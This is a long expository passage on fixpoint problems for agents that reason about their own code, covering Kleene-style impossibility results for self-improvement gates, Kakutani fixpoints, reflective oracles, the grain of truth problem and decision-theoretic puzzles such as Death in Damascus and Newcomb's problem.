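*The Self-Improvement Problem*, from October 2026, uses Kleene's theorem to prove an impossibility result. Moser and colleagues consider a program p, a proposed replacement q, and a gate that always halts and either accepts or rejects q. They ask whether such a gate can accept every improvement and nothing else.

Their simplest score is 1 if a program, given the input 0, halts and outputs 1. Otherwise the score is 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0, and let q obtain its own text, run the gate on the pair (p, q), and do the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

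| Verdict of the gate on q | Output of q | Score of q | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | The gate accepts a program that is no better |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | The gate rejects an improvement |

The gate is wrong either way. Unlike the program that tries to reverse its own action, q always halts, because it only has to wait for the gate.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the proof tools are classical and that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add a version for a searcher, which may read the code of the program that makes the proposals and only has to find one improvement among them if there is one. The searcher also fails, because that program can offer endless copies of p along with one candidate that outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if not. Randomizing doesn't help either, since a gate that always halts and errs with probability at most 1/3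 could be converted into one that never errs.

The guarantees hold again if the searcher considers a fixed number of proposals and runs each for at most T steps, because it can then check them all. A candidate that ran the searcher inside itself would need more than T steps, so it would run out of time, just like the agent designed to reverse its own action before the deadline. However, the searcher now ranks programs by a time-limited score instead of their true score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates over 2k tasks in which every step raises the time-limited score and lowers the true one. Over the whole series, the time-limited score rises from 0 to k and the true score falls from 2k to k, because each new program replaces slow correct answers with a smaller number of fast ones.

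*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses the theorem to design a program that simulates its own source code and modifies it. The paper also proves that improvement is undecidable in general, and cautions that the construction doesn't show that current language models contain any such mechanism.

None of this rules out the search that Kosoy and Appel describe. Their agent compares policies written as finite tables, using a loss it can calculate, so it doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs by what they would do, and no candidate can run the search and reverse the result. If the agent searched through programs instead, some candidates might never halt or might depend on the result of the search.

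## Conditions under which an exact solution exists

Where the brute-force search works, an agent that reads its own source code can come within any chosen margin ε of the best policy for that code. Shrinking ε towards zero leads to a code that meets the fixpoint condition exactly only if the codes found along the way converge to another code.

### From small margins to none

A space of the kind discussed here is compact if every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the space. The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, form a compact space, but the whole numbers don't, because no subsequence of 1, 2, 3, ... converges.

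Suppose the codes form a compact space. Suppose also that p is continuous, so that similar codes carry out similar policies, and that L is jointly continuous, so that a small change to the code and the policy together changes the loss only slightly. Then if there is an ε-solution for every ε above zero, there is an exact solution. Kosoy and Appel don't give this argument, but it is a standard one:

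1. For each n, take a code cₙ whose own loss is within 1/n of the lowest possible loss for cₙ. For every policy π, this means L(cₙ, p(cₙ)) ≤ L(cₙ, π) + 1/n.
2. By compactness, a subsequence of these codes converges to some code c.
3. Along that subsequence, the left side approaches L(c, p(c)) and the right side approaches L(c, π).
4. So L(c, p(c)) ≤ L(c, π) for every π, which is the fixpoint condition.

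Infinite lookup tables form a compact space. In any infinite sequence of tables, some action appears at the first history in infinitely many of them, because there are only finitely many actions. Among those tables, some action appears at the second history in infinitely many, and so on. The actions chosen this way form a table to which a subsequence converges. The map p is also continuous, since a table and its policy are the same thing.

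But the limit argument requires ε-solutions for arbitrarily small ε. Under the loss that penalises agreement with a table's own entries, every table's loss is 1 above the lowest possible, so no ε-solution exists for any ε below 1.

The argument also covers some non-uniform agents, which consist of a program and an infinite advice string. Suppose the program is fixed and always answers, whatever the advice. It reads only finitely many advice symbols before each answer, so p is continuous. If the program has an ε-solution for every ε, with advice that may depend on ε, and the loss is jointly continuous, then some advice string gives an exact solution. But no one has shown that the physicalist loss is continuous for infinite codes.

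### Why the argument fails for programs

In one endless game, the right action in round n is 1 if program number n eventually halts and 0 if it doesn't. A wrong action in round n adds 2^(−n) to the loss, whatever the agent's code. A program that stores the first ten right answers and outputs 0 from then on has a loss of at most 1/1,024. With twenty answers, the loss is at most about one in a million. So an ε-solution exists for every ε > 0, but no program is an exact solution, because a program that was right in every round would solve the halting problem. As the number of stored answers grows, the policies of these programs converge to the infinite table of right answers, which meets the condition but can't be computed by any program.

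Only finitely many programs have at most a given length, and each has a loss that exceeds the lowest loss for its own code by a fixed amount, possibly zero. If none of these programs is exact, the smallest excess is positive, and for any ε below it, an ε-solution must be a longer program. If no program of any length is exact, ε-solutions must therefore grow longer without limit as ε approaches zero.

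Adding infinitely long texts to make the space compact may add agents that have no policy. Suppose the searching agent's text begins with a line that sets ε to 0.1, the next agent's with one that sets it to 0.01, the next with 0.001, and so on. In the limit, the zeros after the decimal point never end, so the instructions never begin. If the line comes at the end instead, the limit has all its instructions but sets ε to 0. An agent with that text may have to search infinitely far ahead and never act, which would leave it without a policy.

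Since the space of policies is compact, some subsequence of the searching agents' policies converges. But there is no loss by which to judge the limit, because each loss belongs to a code and the agents' codes do not approach any working code. Even if the losses L(cₙ, ·) converge uniformly to some function and the limiting policy minimises it, that function need not be the loss of any agent.

### The theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani

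Other theorems give exact solutions without needing ε-solutions first. The best known is by L. E. J. Brouwer, who proved around 1910 that every continuous function from a compact, convex, finite-dimensional set to itself has a fixpoint. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its members.

In one dimension, a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixpoint because its graph starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so the two must meet somewhere. For example, the bank whose borrowers default at a rate of 0.2 + 0.5θ has its fixpoint at 0.4.

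Brouwer's theorem requires one output for each input, but a code may have several best policies. In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem to rules that assign a set B(x) to each x. Some x belongs to its own set B(x) if three premises hold:

- The possible values of x form a compact, convex set that isn't empty.
- Each B(x) is convex and isn't empty.
- The graph is closed. If xₙ approaches x, yₙ approaches y, and every yₙ belongs to B(xₙ), then y belongs to B(x).

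The theorem requires x and the members of B(x) to come from the same space, but the fixpoint condition relates codes to policies. For lookup tables, codes and policies coincide. For other agents, it is enough to have a continuous map s that sends each policy π to a code s(π) that implements it. The theorem then applies to the map π ↦ B(s(π)).

Deterministic tables with a jointly continuous loss satisfy most of these conditions. The tables form a compact space, so the continuous loss has a minimum and every table has a best policy. The graph is closed because, if each yₙ is at least as good as every other policy under the loss for xₙ, the same inequality holds in the limit.

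Kakutani's theorem does not guarantee a fixpoint when an agent is restricted to deterministic policies, because the set of those policies is not convex. For example, an agent that chooses once between two actions has only two deterministic policies. If the loss is higher when its policy matches the one in its source code, the best response to each policy is the other policy, so no fixpoint exists. The theorem's other conditions all hold in this case.

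### Repairing the matching example with randomisation

To fill the gap between the two tables, let a table contain a probability. It shows the number q and takes action 1 with probability q. Someone reads the table and draws an action with the same probability, using a separate source of randomness. The loss is 1 if the agent's action matches the reader's and 0 otherwise. If we suppose that the agent takes action 1 with probability r, its expected loss is

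L(q, r) = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r).

For a table that shows q, the best r is 1 if q is below 1/2 and 0 if q is above it. At q = 1/2, every r is equally good.

| Shown q | Best r | Lowest loss | The table's own loss | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 0.49 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.5002 | 0.0102 |
| 0.5 | Any | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.12 |

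The only solution is q = r = 1/2, with a loss of 1/2. In the endless version of the example, a table with 1/2 at every history is also a solution, with the same loss.

Every policy has a loss of 1/2 for this code, so its physicalist intelligence is 0 bits even with an exact solution. Kakutani's theorem also doesn't guarantee a good solution. If the loss rewards agreement, the solutions q = 0 and q = 1 have a loss of 0, but a third solution, q = 1/2, has a loss of 1/2.

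Whoever reads the agent's code must not know the outcome of its random draw. If the agent computes its random numbers from a starting value in its code, the reader can repeat the calculation. The agent is then deterministic again, and the reader can always match it.

The repair also fails if the loss jumps. Suppose the reader guesses the agent's more likely action instead of drawing at random, and guesses 0 in a tie. If q is above 1/2, the reader guesses 1 and action 0 is best; otherwise the reader guesses 0 and action 1 is best. No table is therefore a solution, and every table falls short of the best action by at least 1/2. The graph isn't closed here, since action 0 is best for every q just above 1/2 but not at 1/2 itself. If the reader tossed a fair coin to break ties, q = 1/2 would again be a solution.

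With several histories, how the agent randomises also matters. Suppose a world runs two copies of the agent, one in a red room and one in a green room, and the loss is 0 if they choose the same action and 1 if they don't. "Always choose action 0" and "always choose action 1" are both best policies. The table halfway between them gives each action probability 1/2 in each room, but the copies draw separately and disagree half the time. The best policies therefore don't form a convex set among tables that list action probabilities for each room.

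The agent's best responses form a convex set if it randomly draws a whole policy at the start and follows it from then on. Its code would then be a probability distribution over policies. For the coin game, that takes 59,048 independent numbers, compared with 20 for a table that gives probabilities at each history. Harold Kuhn proved that the two ways of randomising are equivalent for a player who remembers everything it has seen and done. But a copy in a red room cannot remember what a copy in a green room drew, so the copies would need to share one random draw, which must still be hidden from anyone who reads their code.

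Kakutani's theorem doesn't ensure that a program can find the solution. Suppose the reader draws twice from the table, action 1 has a loss of 1 if both draws are 1 and 0 otherwise, and action 0 always has a loss of 1/2. The solution is then q² = 1/2, or q ≈ 0.707. This number is irrational, but a program can compute it to any precision and act with exactly that probability. In two or more dimensions, however, a computable continuous function can have fixpoints but no computable ones, by a standard result of computable analysis. In such a case, an infinite table could give an exact solution, but no program could.

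### What the 2021 formalism would need

Kosoy and Appel's policies are deterministic, but their formalism allows a world to show the agent a coin toss before it acts. A table then has one entry for heads and one for tails, so the possible tables are 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the reader tosses a separate coin and looks up the entry for the result, tables 01 and 10 both give q = 1/2, so both are exact solutions.

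But a finite number of coin tosses can produce only some probabilities. If the loss is 1 for matching on action 1 and 1/2 for matching on action 0, the solution is q = 1/3, and the closest an agent can get with ten tosses is 341/1,024. If the loss compares the policy with the table's entry at each history, as in the original counterexample, tosses only add entries to the table, and there is still no exact table.

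Proper random policies would need a new definition of loss. The agent judges each policy by its worst case, so the definition must specify whether the worst case can depend on the agent's random draw. Suppose action 0 has a loss of 1 in one world and 0 in another, and action 1 has the reverse. Either action alone has a worst-case loss of 1. If the draw can't affect which world is real, tossing a fair coin reduces the loss to 1/2. If it can, the loss is still 1. In this example the best policies form a convex set under either definition, so the worst-case rule itself doesn't prevent Kakutani's theorem from applying.

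The simplest extension would define the loss of a random policy as the average of the losses of the deterministic policies it might select. If the horizon is finite, each code is a distribution over whole policies, and the loss changes continuously with the code, then Kakutani's theorem gives an exact solution. The continuity assumption is doubtful because there are infinitely many such codes, and Kosoy and Appel's proof that the bridge transform is continuous covers only finite sets.

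### Giving every agent the same oracle

A non-uniform agent could also be a finite program that consults an oracle shared by all agents. Kleene's recursion theorem still holds for such programs, because the proof involves only editing their text and doesn't depend on what each instruction does. The exact result for programs without an oracle also holds here, and the procedure that finds a best policy may now use the oracle.

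An agent with a halting oracle, which determines whether any ordinary program stops, can calculate Solomonoff's simplicity prior with any desired precision. But a physicalist agent's hypotheses describe worlds that may run the agent itself, so they must include programs that consult the oracle, and the oracle can't determine which of those stop. A stronger oracle could, but an agent that used it would need hypotheses about programs that consult the stronger oracle, and so on without end.

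Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, states this regress precisely for prediction. Any oracle A with definite answers defines a class of hypotheses, those whose probabilities a program with access to A can approximate from below. The best predictor for this class is only limit computable for programs that use A. The Turing jump of A, an oracle that solves the halting problem for those programs, makes the predictor computable. But the jump also defines a larger class of hypotheses, whose best predictor is not computable even with the jump.

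Games between programs have the same difficulty. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) discusses Matching Pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code, they can't both predict correctly, because the one about to lose would switch. If each tries to run the other, neither finishes. A halting oracle lets a player predict an ordinary program, but not an opponent that also has the oracle.

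The regress comes from a rich prior. If an agent has only finitely many hypotheses and can calculate the loss under each with its current oracle, it doesn't need a stronger one.

### How a reflective oracle stops the regress

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's solution is a reflective oracle, which may answer at random. Given a program and a number p, it answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. To be reflective, the oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer yes with any probability.

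Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes with certainty, and the program would never output 1. If 1 − x were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no with certainty, and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictions, so x must be 1/2. If the program asks about 0.3 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning gives x = 0.7.

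Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist using the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. They consider pairs of infinite lists. The first list gives a probability that the oracle answers yes to each question, and the second gives a probability that each program outputs 1. Each entry can be any number from 0 to 1, so the set of all such pairs is compact and convex.

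For each pair, the proof defines a set of acceptable new pairs. In a new pair, the answer to a question is yes if the program's old probability is above p, no if it is below, and anything if the two are equal. A program's new probability is the old probability of the program that remains after one step of computation. If that step is a fair coin toss, for example, the new probability is the average of the old probabilities of the two possible continuations. A reflective oracle corresponds to a pair that belongs to its own set of acceptable new pairs.

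The premises hold because a tie allows any number from 0 to 1. This makes the set of acceptable pairs convex and the graph closed. If a program's probability is above p in the limit, it must be above p from some point in the sequence onward. Every answer after that point is yes, so the limiting answer is also yes. The reader who always guessed 0 in a tie broke the closed-graph premise.

An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two actions. Let u(0) and u(1) be their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program E that outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent queries the oracle on whether it is above 1/2 and takes action 1 if the oracle returns yes. In Fallenstein and colleagues' example, action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15. If these have utilities of 1 and 0.75, E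 outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle returns no and the agent takes the $20.

The world that E describes may contain the agent itself, so the method can handle a loss for which no deterministic program meets the fixpoint condition. Let the loss be 1 if the action under consideration matches what the code actually does. If the agent takes action 1 with probability x, then u(1) is 1 − x and u(0) is x, so E outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. As with the contrary program above, x must be 1/2. The agent then meets the fixpoint condition with a loss of 1/2. It gets its answer from a single query, which avoids the infinite loop of the deterministic program that runs itself.

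The agent's behavior now depends partly on the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. They also proved that for every equilibrium of a game with finitely many players and actions, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. If one equilibrium is much worse for everyone than another, the agents may end up playing the worse one.

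### The grain of truth problem

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever and learn about one another. They proved that the players approach an equilibrium if each one acts optimally given its beliefs and starts with a prior that gives positive probability to the strategies the others use, a condition they called a grain of truth. But a player's best strategy may be one that the other players hadn't considered. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses of players who believe that everyone's strategy comes from that class.

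Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) illustrate this in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players gain if both cooperate, but each does better in a single round by defecting. They consider the strategies that cooperate until some round t, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. A player who expects only these strategies has a best response in the same class. If one adds tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

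Leike and colleagues consider the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with a reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy and the optimal strategies for a wide range of priors over the class. Finding a best response requires no stronger oracle than the one the other players already have.

The 2015 proof that reflective oracles exist used the axiom of choice and gave no construction. Leike and colleagues construct a limit-computable reflective oracle from finite approximations. An approximation at stage k answers the first k questions with multiples of 2^(−k), and one can check its consistency by running each program in those questions for at most k steps. Each stage has finitely many approximations, and an algorithm searches through them for a sequence that converges to a reflective oracle. This resembles the compactness argument for codes, except that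 here the limit is a working oracle.

A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs output, but Leike and colleagues proved that it can't solve the halting problem in general. If it could, a program could use the solution to calculate the limit computable oracle's answer about the program itself and then do the opposite with certainty, which the definition of a reflective oracle rules out. The oracle's random answers leave out enough information to prevent this.

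When the players don't know the game either, they may not reach equilibrium even if each plays optimally by its own beliefs. A player who thinks an action might do permanent damage may never try it, and so never learn that it was safe. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. They prove that in any computable game, such agents approach an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

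*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, 2025) solves Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which players know the game and act optimally given their beliefs. The 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution because it concentrated on Thompson sampling. The 2025 paper also extends reflective oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs, which helps in describing agents with many actions and observations.

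A solution to the grain of truth problem doesn't solve the fixpoint problem for source code. In the grain of truth problem, a player's best strategy depends on the other players' strategies, and Wyeth and colleagues show that the player's own strategy doesn't change the environment it faces. The circularity arises through the other players' reasoning. In Kosoy and Appel's problem, it can arise with a single agent, because the agent's own code affects its loss.

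### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* comes closer to that problem. Its agents have beliefs about universes that contain them, so they predict their own actions as well as their observations. An agent's policy depends on these predictions, whose correctness depends in turn on the policy. To learn, the agent needs a hypothesis class that includes the universe in which it follows that policy. Meulemans, Nasser and their co-authors construct agents with such a class, which also includes every computable universe. They use reflective oracles, relying on the 2015 work for the oracles' existence.

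The prior assigns higher probability to universes with shorter descriptions. If two agents share a program, the description has to include that program only once, so the prior also assigns higher probability to universes whose agents resemble each other. An agent can then treat its own action as evidence about what similar agents will do.

These agents approach what *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is within ε of the best according to its own beliefs about a universe that includes itself. This resembles the fixpoint condition, with beliefs in place of the code's loss. But a physicalist agent computes the loss by supposing that its code c follows π, whereas these agents treat their own actions as evidence about the universe. Because the standard is subjective, an agent may also remain wrong about what would have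 followed from an action it never takes, even though its predictions of what actually happens become accurate.

Kusum connects reflective oracles with the kind of uncertainty that infra-Bayesianism is meant to handle. In one version of Kosoy's string with unexplained odd bits, every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it. The usual Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this pattern, because an adversary can use the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits so that its predictions of the even bits stay uncertain.

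A version of Solomonoff's predictor with a reflective oracle learns the rule. Kusum compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule on the even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on the odd bits. This hypothesis is in the predictor's class because programs with the oracle can calculate those forecasts. The predictor can therefore do worse than the hypothesis by only a limited total amount, which depends on the length of the rule. The result also covers rules that only keep a probability between two bounds. If a rule and the fixed overhead take 100 bits to describe, the forecasts are expected to miss the permitted range by more than 0.1 at most about 3,466 times, however long the string is.

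A single Bayesian predictor can learn some of the patterns that Kosoy uses to motivate sets of distributions. But Kusum doesn't consider agents that act. Kosoy and Appel also use sets because their test for running programs fails when the agent has a single distribution.

None of this work appears to apply reflective oracles to physicalist agents, and the two don't fit together easily. The 2021 test for whether the universe runs a program relies on the program having one definite output, but a program that uses a reflective oracle may have only a probability of each output. The oracle also links programs, because it must give the same answers about two programs with the same behaviour wherever its answers are forced. In the lamp example, such a link between c₁ and c₂ was enough to make the universe count as running c₂.

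An agent could also ask the oracle about itself. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents can do this safely because their world model specifies the outcome of every action, including those they don't take. A physicalist agent has to work out these outcomes from its uncertainty about its own output, and an oracle that revealed the output would remove that uncertainty.

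## Decision problems with the same structure

People can also face a version of the fixpoint problem when the best thing for them to do depends on what they are about to do. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1970s.

### Death in Damascus

In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a man who meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, because the appointment had been in Aleppo. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) uses their version of the story, in which Death works from an appointment book that names a city. Death wrote the entry weeks ago, relying on very accurate predictions, and the man dies if and only if he is in that city. He knows all this and has to choose where to spend the day.

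Suppose the book is right nine times in ten, whichever city the man ends up in. Let the loss be 1 if he dies and 0 if he lives. Nothing he does now can change the entry. If he thinks it names Damascus with probability p, staying has an expected loss of p and leaving has an expected loss of 1 − p. But p depends on what he expects himself to do:

| What he has decided | p | Loss of staying | Loss of leaving |
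|---|---|---|---|
| To stay in Damascus | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| To go to Aleppo | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Once he settles on a city, the other one looks safer. The table has the same pattern as the loss that no lookup table could satisfy, except that Death occasionally makes mistakes.

Richard Jeffrey gave a name to what is missing here. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, credits him with bringing an equilibrium concept into the theory of individual choice, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. A choice is ratifiable if no other act has a higher expected utility once one supposes that one has finally decided on it. In terms of loss, let M(d, a) be the expected loss of act a for someone who has decided on d. The decision d is ratifiable if

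M(d, d) = min_a M(d, a).

Neither row of the table passes, so neither staying nor leaving is ratifiable.

The formula looks like the fixpoint condition with a decision in place of the code and an act in place of the policy, but the two conditions differ in what stays fixed. A man who has decided to stay knows what he will do, and his beliefs about the book reflect it. A physicalist agent calculates L(c, π) from the text of c while still uncertain about what c does. Each decision also corresponds to exactly one act, whereas many codes can carry out the same policy.

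### Whether the man has to toss a coin

Harper proposed in 1986 that the man should randomise. If he tosses a fair coin and Death can't foresee the result, the book is right only half the time. Staying and leaving both have a loss of 1/2, so the mixture is ratifiable. The best argument for randomising is that about fifty of a hundred people who toss the coin survive, compared with about ten of a hundred who choose in a way Death can predict. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, treats a version in which Death predicts the man's probabilities exactly but not the toss. Mixing evenly is then the only optimal policy.

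But in a variant by Paul Weirich, randomising can't save the man, because Death would know if he did it and would come for him wherever he was. Armendt thinks ruling out randomising in this way is an extra restriction imposed from outside, but also warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it.

Another answer is that the man may choose either city, once he has finished deliberating. Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which people keep revising their beliefs about what they will do. If the man starts out 25% confident that he will leave, p is 0.7, so leaving has a loss of 0.3 and looks better than staying. He becomes more confident that he will leave, say 40%, which reduces p to 0.58 and makes leaving less attractive. If he revises smoothly, he ends up at 50%, where both acts have a loss of 0.5 and he has no reason to revise further. He can then pick either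 one, as with any tie. The argument for deliberating this way is that a rational choice should rest on everything one believes at the time, including beliefs about oneself.

The tie moves away from 50% if the journey itself adds to the loss of leaving. If it adds 0.2, the man stops revising when he is 37.5% confident that he will leave. If it adds more than 0.8, there is no instability, because staying is ratifiable.

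Picking a city doesn't protect the man the way flipping a coin would. At the tie, each act has an expected loss of 0.5 with the entry held fixed, but he should still expect to die with probability 0.9, because Death predicts picks as well as he predicts any other choice.

Armendt argues that none of this is a defect in causal decision theory, which compares acts by their effects. He defends the theory against Andy Egan's Murder Lesion case, in which Mary is considering shooting her rival Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. She is a good shot, but most people who attempt murder have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. Suppose that while she expects not to shoot, she thinks a shot would hit with probability 0.8, so shooting has an expected value of 6. Once she has decided to shoot, she lowers that probability to 0.2, and the expected value falls to −6. Neither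 act is therefore ratifiable.

Egan objects that causal decision theory recommends that Mary shoot, which seems plainly irrational. Armendt replies that the theory endorses shooting only on her initial beliefs, and that its endorsement changes when her beliefs do. On this view, Egan mistakenly holds the theory to advice based on beliefs Mary no longer has. The reply convincingly defends the theory's consistency, but it leaves Mary with no act she could decide on and still endorse.

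Only some of these answers carry over to code. A program can randomise if its draw stays hidden, but a lookup table doesn't deliberate, so its deliberation can't end in a tie. The counterpart to Armendt's reply is that some priors allow no perfect agent, which need not count against the definition of one.

### Newcomb's problem

Even when a ratifiable choice exists, it may not be the one that turns out best. Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the player to take both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the payoffs:

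| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so only taking both is ratifiable. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000.

Bell and colleagues use smaller rewards and a predictor who responds to the player's probabilities. If the player takes one box with probability x, taking one box pays 10x on average and taking both pays 5 + 10x. Taking both is always better by 5. But the average reward of the whole policy is

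x · 10x + (1 − x)(5 + 10x) = 5 + 5x,

which is highest when x = 1. The only ratifiable policy earns 5, while the best one earns 10. This matches the gap between meeting the fixpoint condition and having the lowest own loss.

The gap can be much wider. In another of their examples, the rewards of two actions fall steeply as x, the probability of the first action, moves away from 1/2:

- the first action pays 1 − 100(x − 1/2)²
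- the second action pays −100(x − 1/2)²

The first action always gives 1 more reward, so the only ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which gives a reward of −24. Taking it 50.5% of the time would give about 0.5.

This matters for machine learning because many systems learn by estimating the value of each action under their current policy. Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable. A learner in Newcomb's problem can therefore settle only on taking both boxes. In Death in Damascus, a learner that mostly takes whichever action looks best never settles, because it never mixes evenly. Bell and colleagues also show how this might happen to self-driving cars. If a car tries careful and aggressive driving on random days, careful driving may look better. But once other drivers know that every car of that type is careful, they may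 start cutting in.

For this reason, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) evaluates policies more directly. It implements a small infra-Bayesian agent for problems like Newcomb's, with finitely many outcomes and one decision at a time.

Causal decision theorists know that people who take one box end up richer, but reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can also accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, while denying that taking one box is itself rational. Once the money is in place, the disposition can no longer affect what the boxes contain, and taking both yields an extra $1,000. Orseau and Ring's programmers are in the position of someone cultivating a disposition, since they choose a program before the environment responds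 to it.

### Judging a policy by its overall result

Updateless decision theorists think an agent should choose the policy with the best overall result and then follow it, whatever it observes. They therefore reject the distinction between a good disposition and a good act. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates this view with several kinds of blackmail.

In one problem, an AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the system perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends the system a message asking for $100 million if either there is no scandal and the system would pay, or there is a scandal and the system would refuse. The message explains this rule.

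Evidential decision theory judges an act by what one would expect to be true given that one does it. On receiving the message, an evidential agent reasons that paying means there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means there is a scandal and a loss of $150 million. So it pays. The result looks different if one compares whole policies:

- An agent that pays receives the message whenever there is no scandal. Its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million.
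- An agent that refuses never hands over any money. Its expected loss is 0.004 × $150 million, or $0.6 million.

A causal agent refuses here, since paying can't affect the scandal, but it gives in to a different threat. Suppose the researcher can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident that the agent would pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing, so the causal agent pays. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus. An agent with a policy of refusing never faces the threat.

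A causal agent could commit to refusing before the researcher sees its code. But if the researcher already has a copy of the original code, the agent will reason that a commitment made now can't affect what the researcher predicts from that copy. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that, besides choosing whole policies, the agent must treat its decision as the output of an algorithm and suppose that this output changes wherever the algorithm runs. If two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, supposing that one cooperates means supposing that both do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later built functional decision theory around the same idea, that an agent chooses the output of its decision function everywhere the function runs.

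Updateless theorists would also want to know how Death decides whom to warn, according to the Alignment Forum article *Death in Damascus*. Death can't warn everyone who is about to die without regard to their policies. Someone due to die in Damascus might flee to Aleppo if warned, and Death wouldn't be waiting there. A person's policy can therefore affect whether they get the warning, which the original story leaves out.

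Physicalist agents are closer to this view than to Jeffrey's. Suppose Newcomb's predictor fills the boxes by running the agent's code c, and the agent cares only about the money. To evaluate taking one box, the agent supposes that c outputs "one box". This also applies when the predictor runs c, so the opaque box is full. Taking one box has the lower loss, and a program that does so meets the fixpoint condition, although the choice isn't ratifiable.

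The same change removes the instability from Death in Damascus. If Death runs c and writes down the wrong city one time in ten, then supposing that c stays gives a loss of 0.9, and so does supposing that it leaves. Both policies are best, and any code that chooses a city meets the condition. (This assumes that the agent acts before it has any memories to doubt, and that it doesn't count what its simulated copy goes through.)

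For a physicalist agent, a predictor that runs the code doesn't create the fixpoint problem in these cases. A predictor that uses the text in some other way might create it, if the agent's supposition about c leaves the prediction unchanged. The lookup tables in their boxes failed for this reason. If the predictor uses a different program that gives the same answers as c, the result depends on whether the prior links the two programs. Soares and Fallenstein thought no one had yet found a fully satisfactory way to work out what follows from supposing a different output.

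Kosoy noticed in 2013 that if writing a program is itself a decision, what counts as a maximally intelligent agent depends on the choice of decision theory. Her simplest measure, how well things go in universes that contain the program, corresponds to evidential decision theory. Her measure based on an imaginary intervention corresponds to causal decision theory, so the program that scores highest on it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

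Kosoy's updateless version uses a predictor that knows the physics of the universe but has limited computing time. She asked how much being told which program the machine contains would improve the predictor's estimate of the utility. The improvement is zero with unlimited time, because the predictor can work out the program from the physics, and also zero with almost no time, because it can't make use of the information. Kosoy chose the amount of time in between that gives the greatest improvement. With that much time, the predictor is still uncertain which program the machine contains, but it can work out what each program would lead to. The 2021 framework similarly needs an agent that doesn't know its own output.

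### Outcomes that depend on how an agent is written

Decision theorists often compare theories only on fair problems. A problem is fair in this sense if outcomes may depend on what an agent does, or would do, but not on how it is written. If two codes carry out the same policy, the world must treat them alike. (Kosoy and Appel's fair counterfactual is a separate idea, about which memories an agent should trust.)

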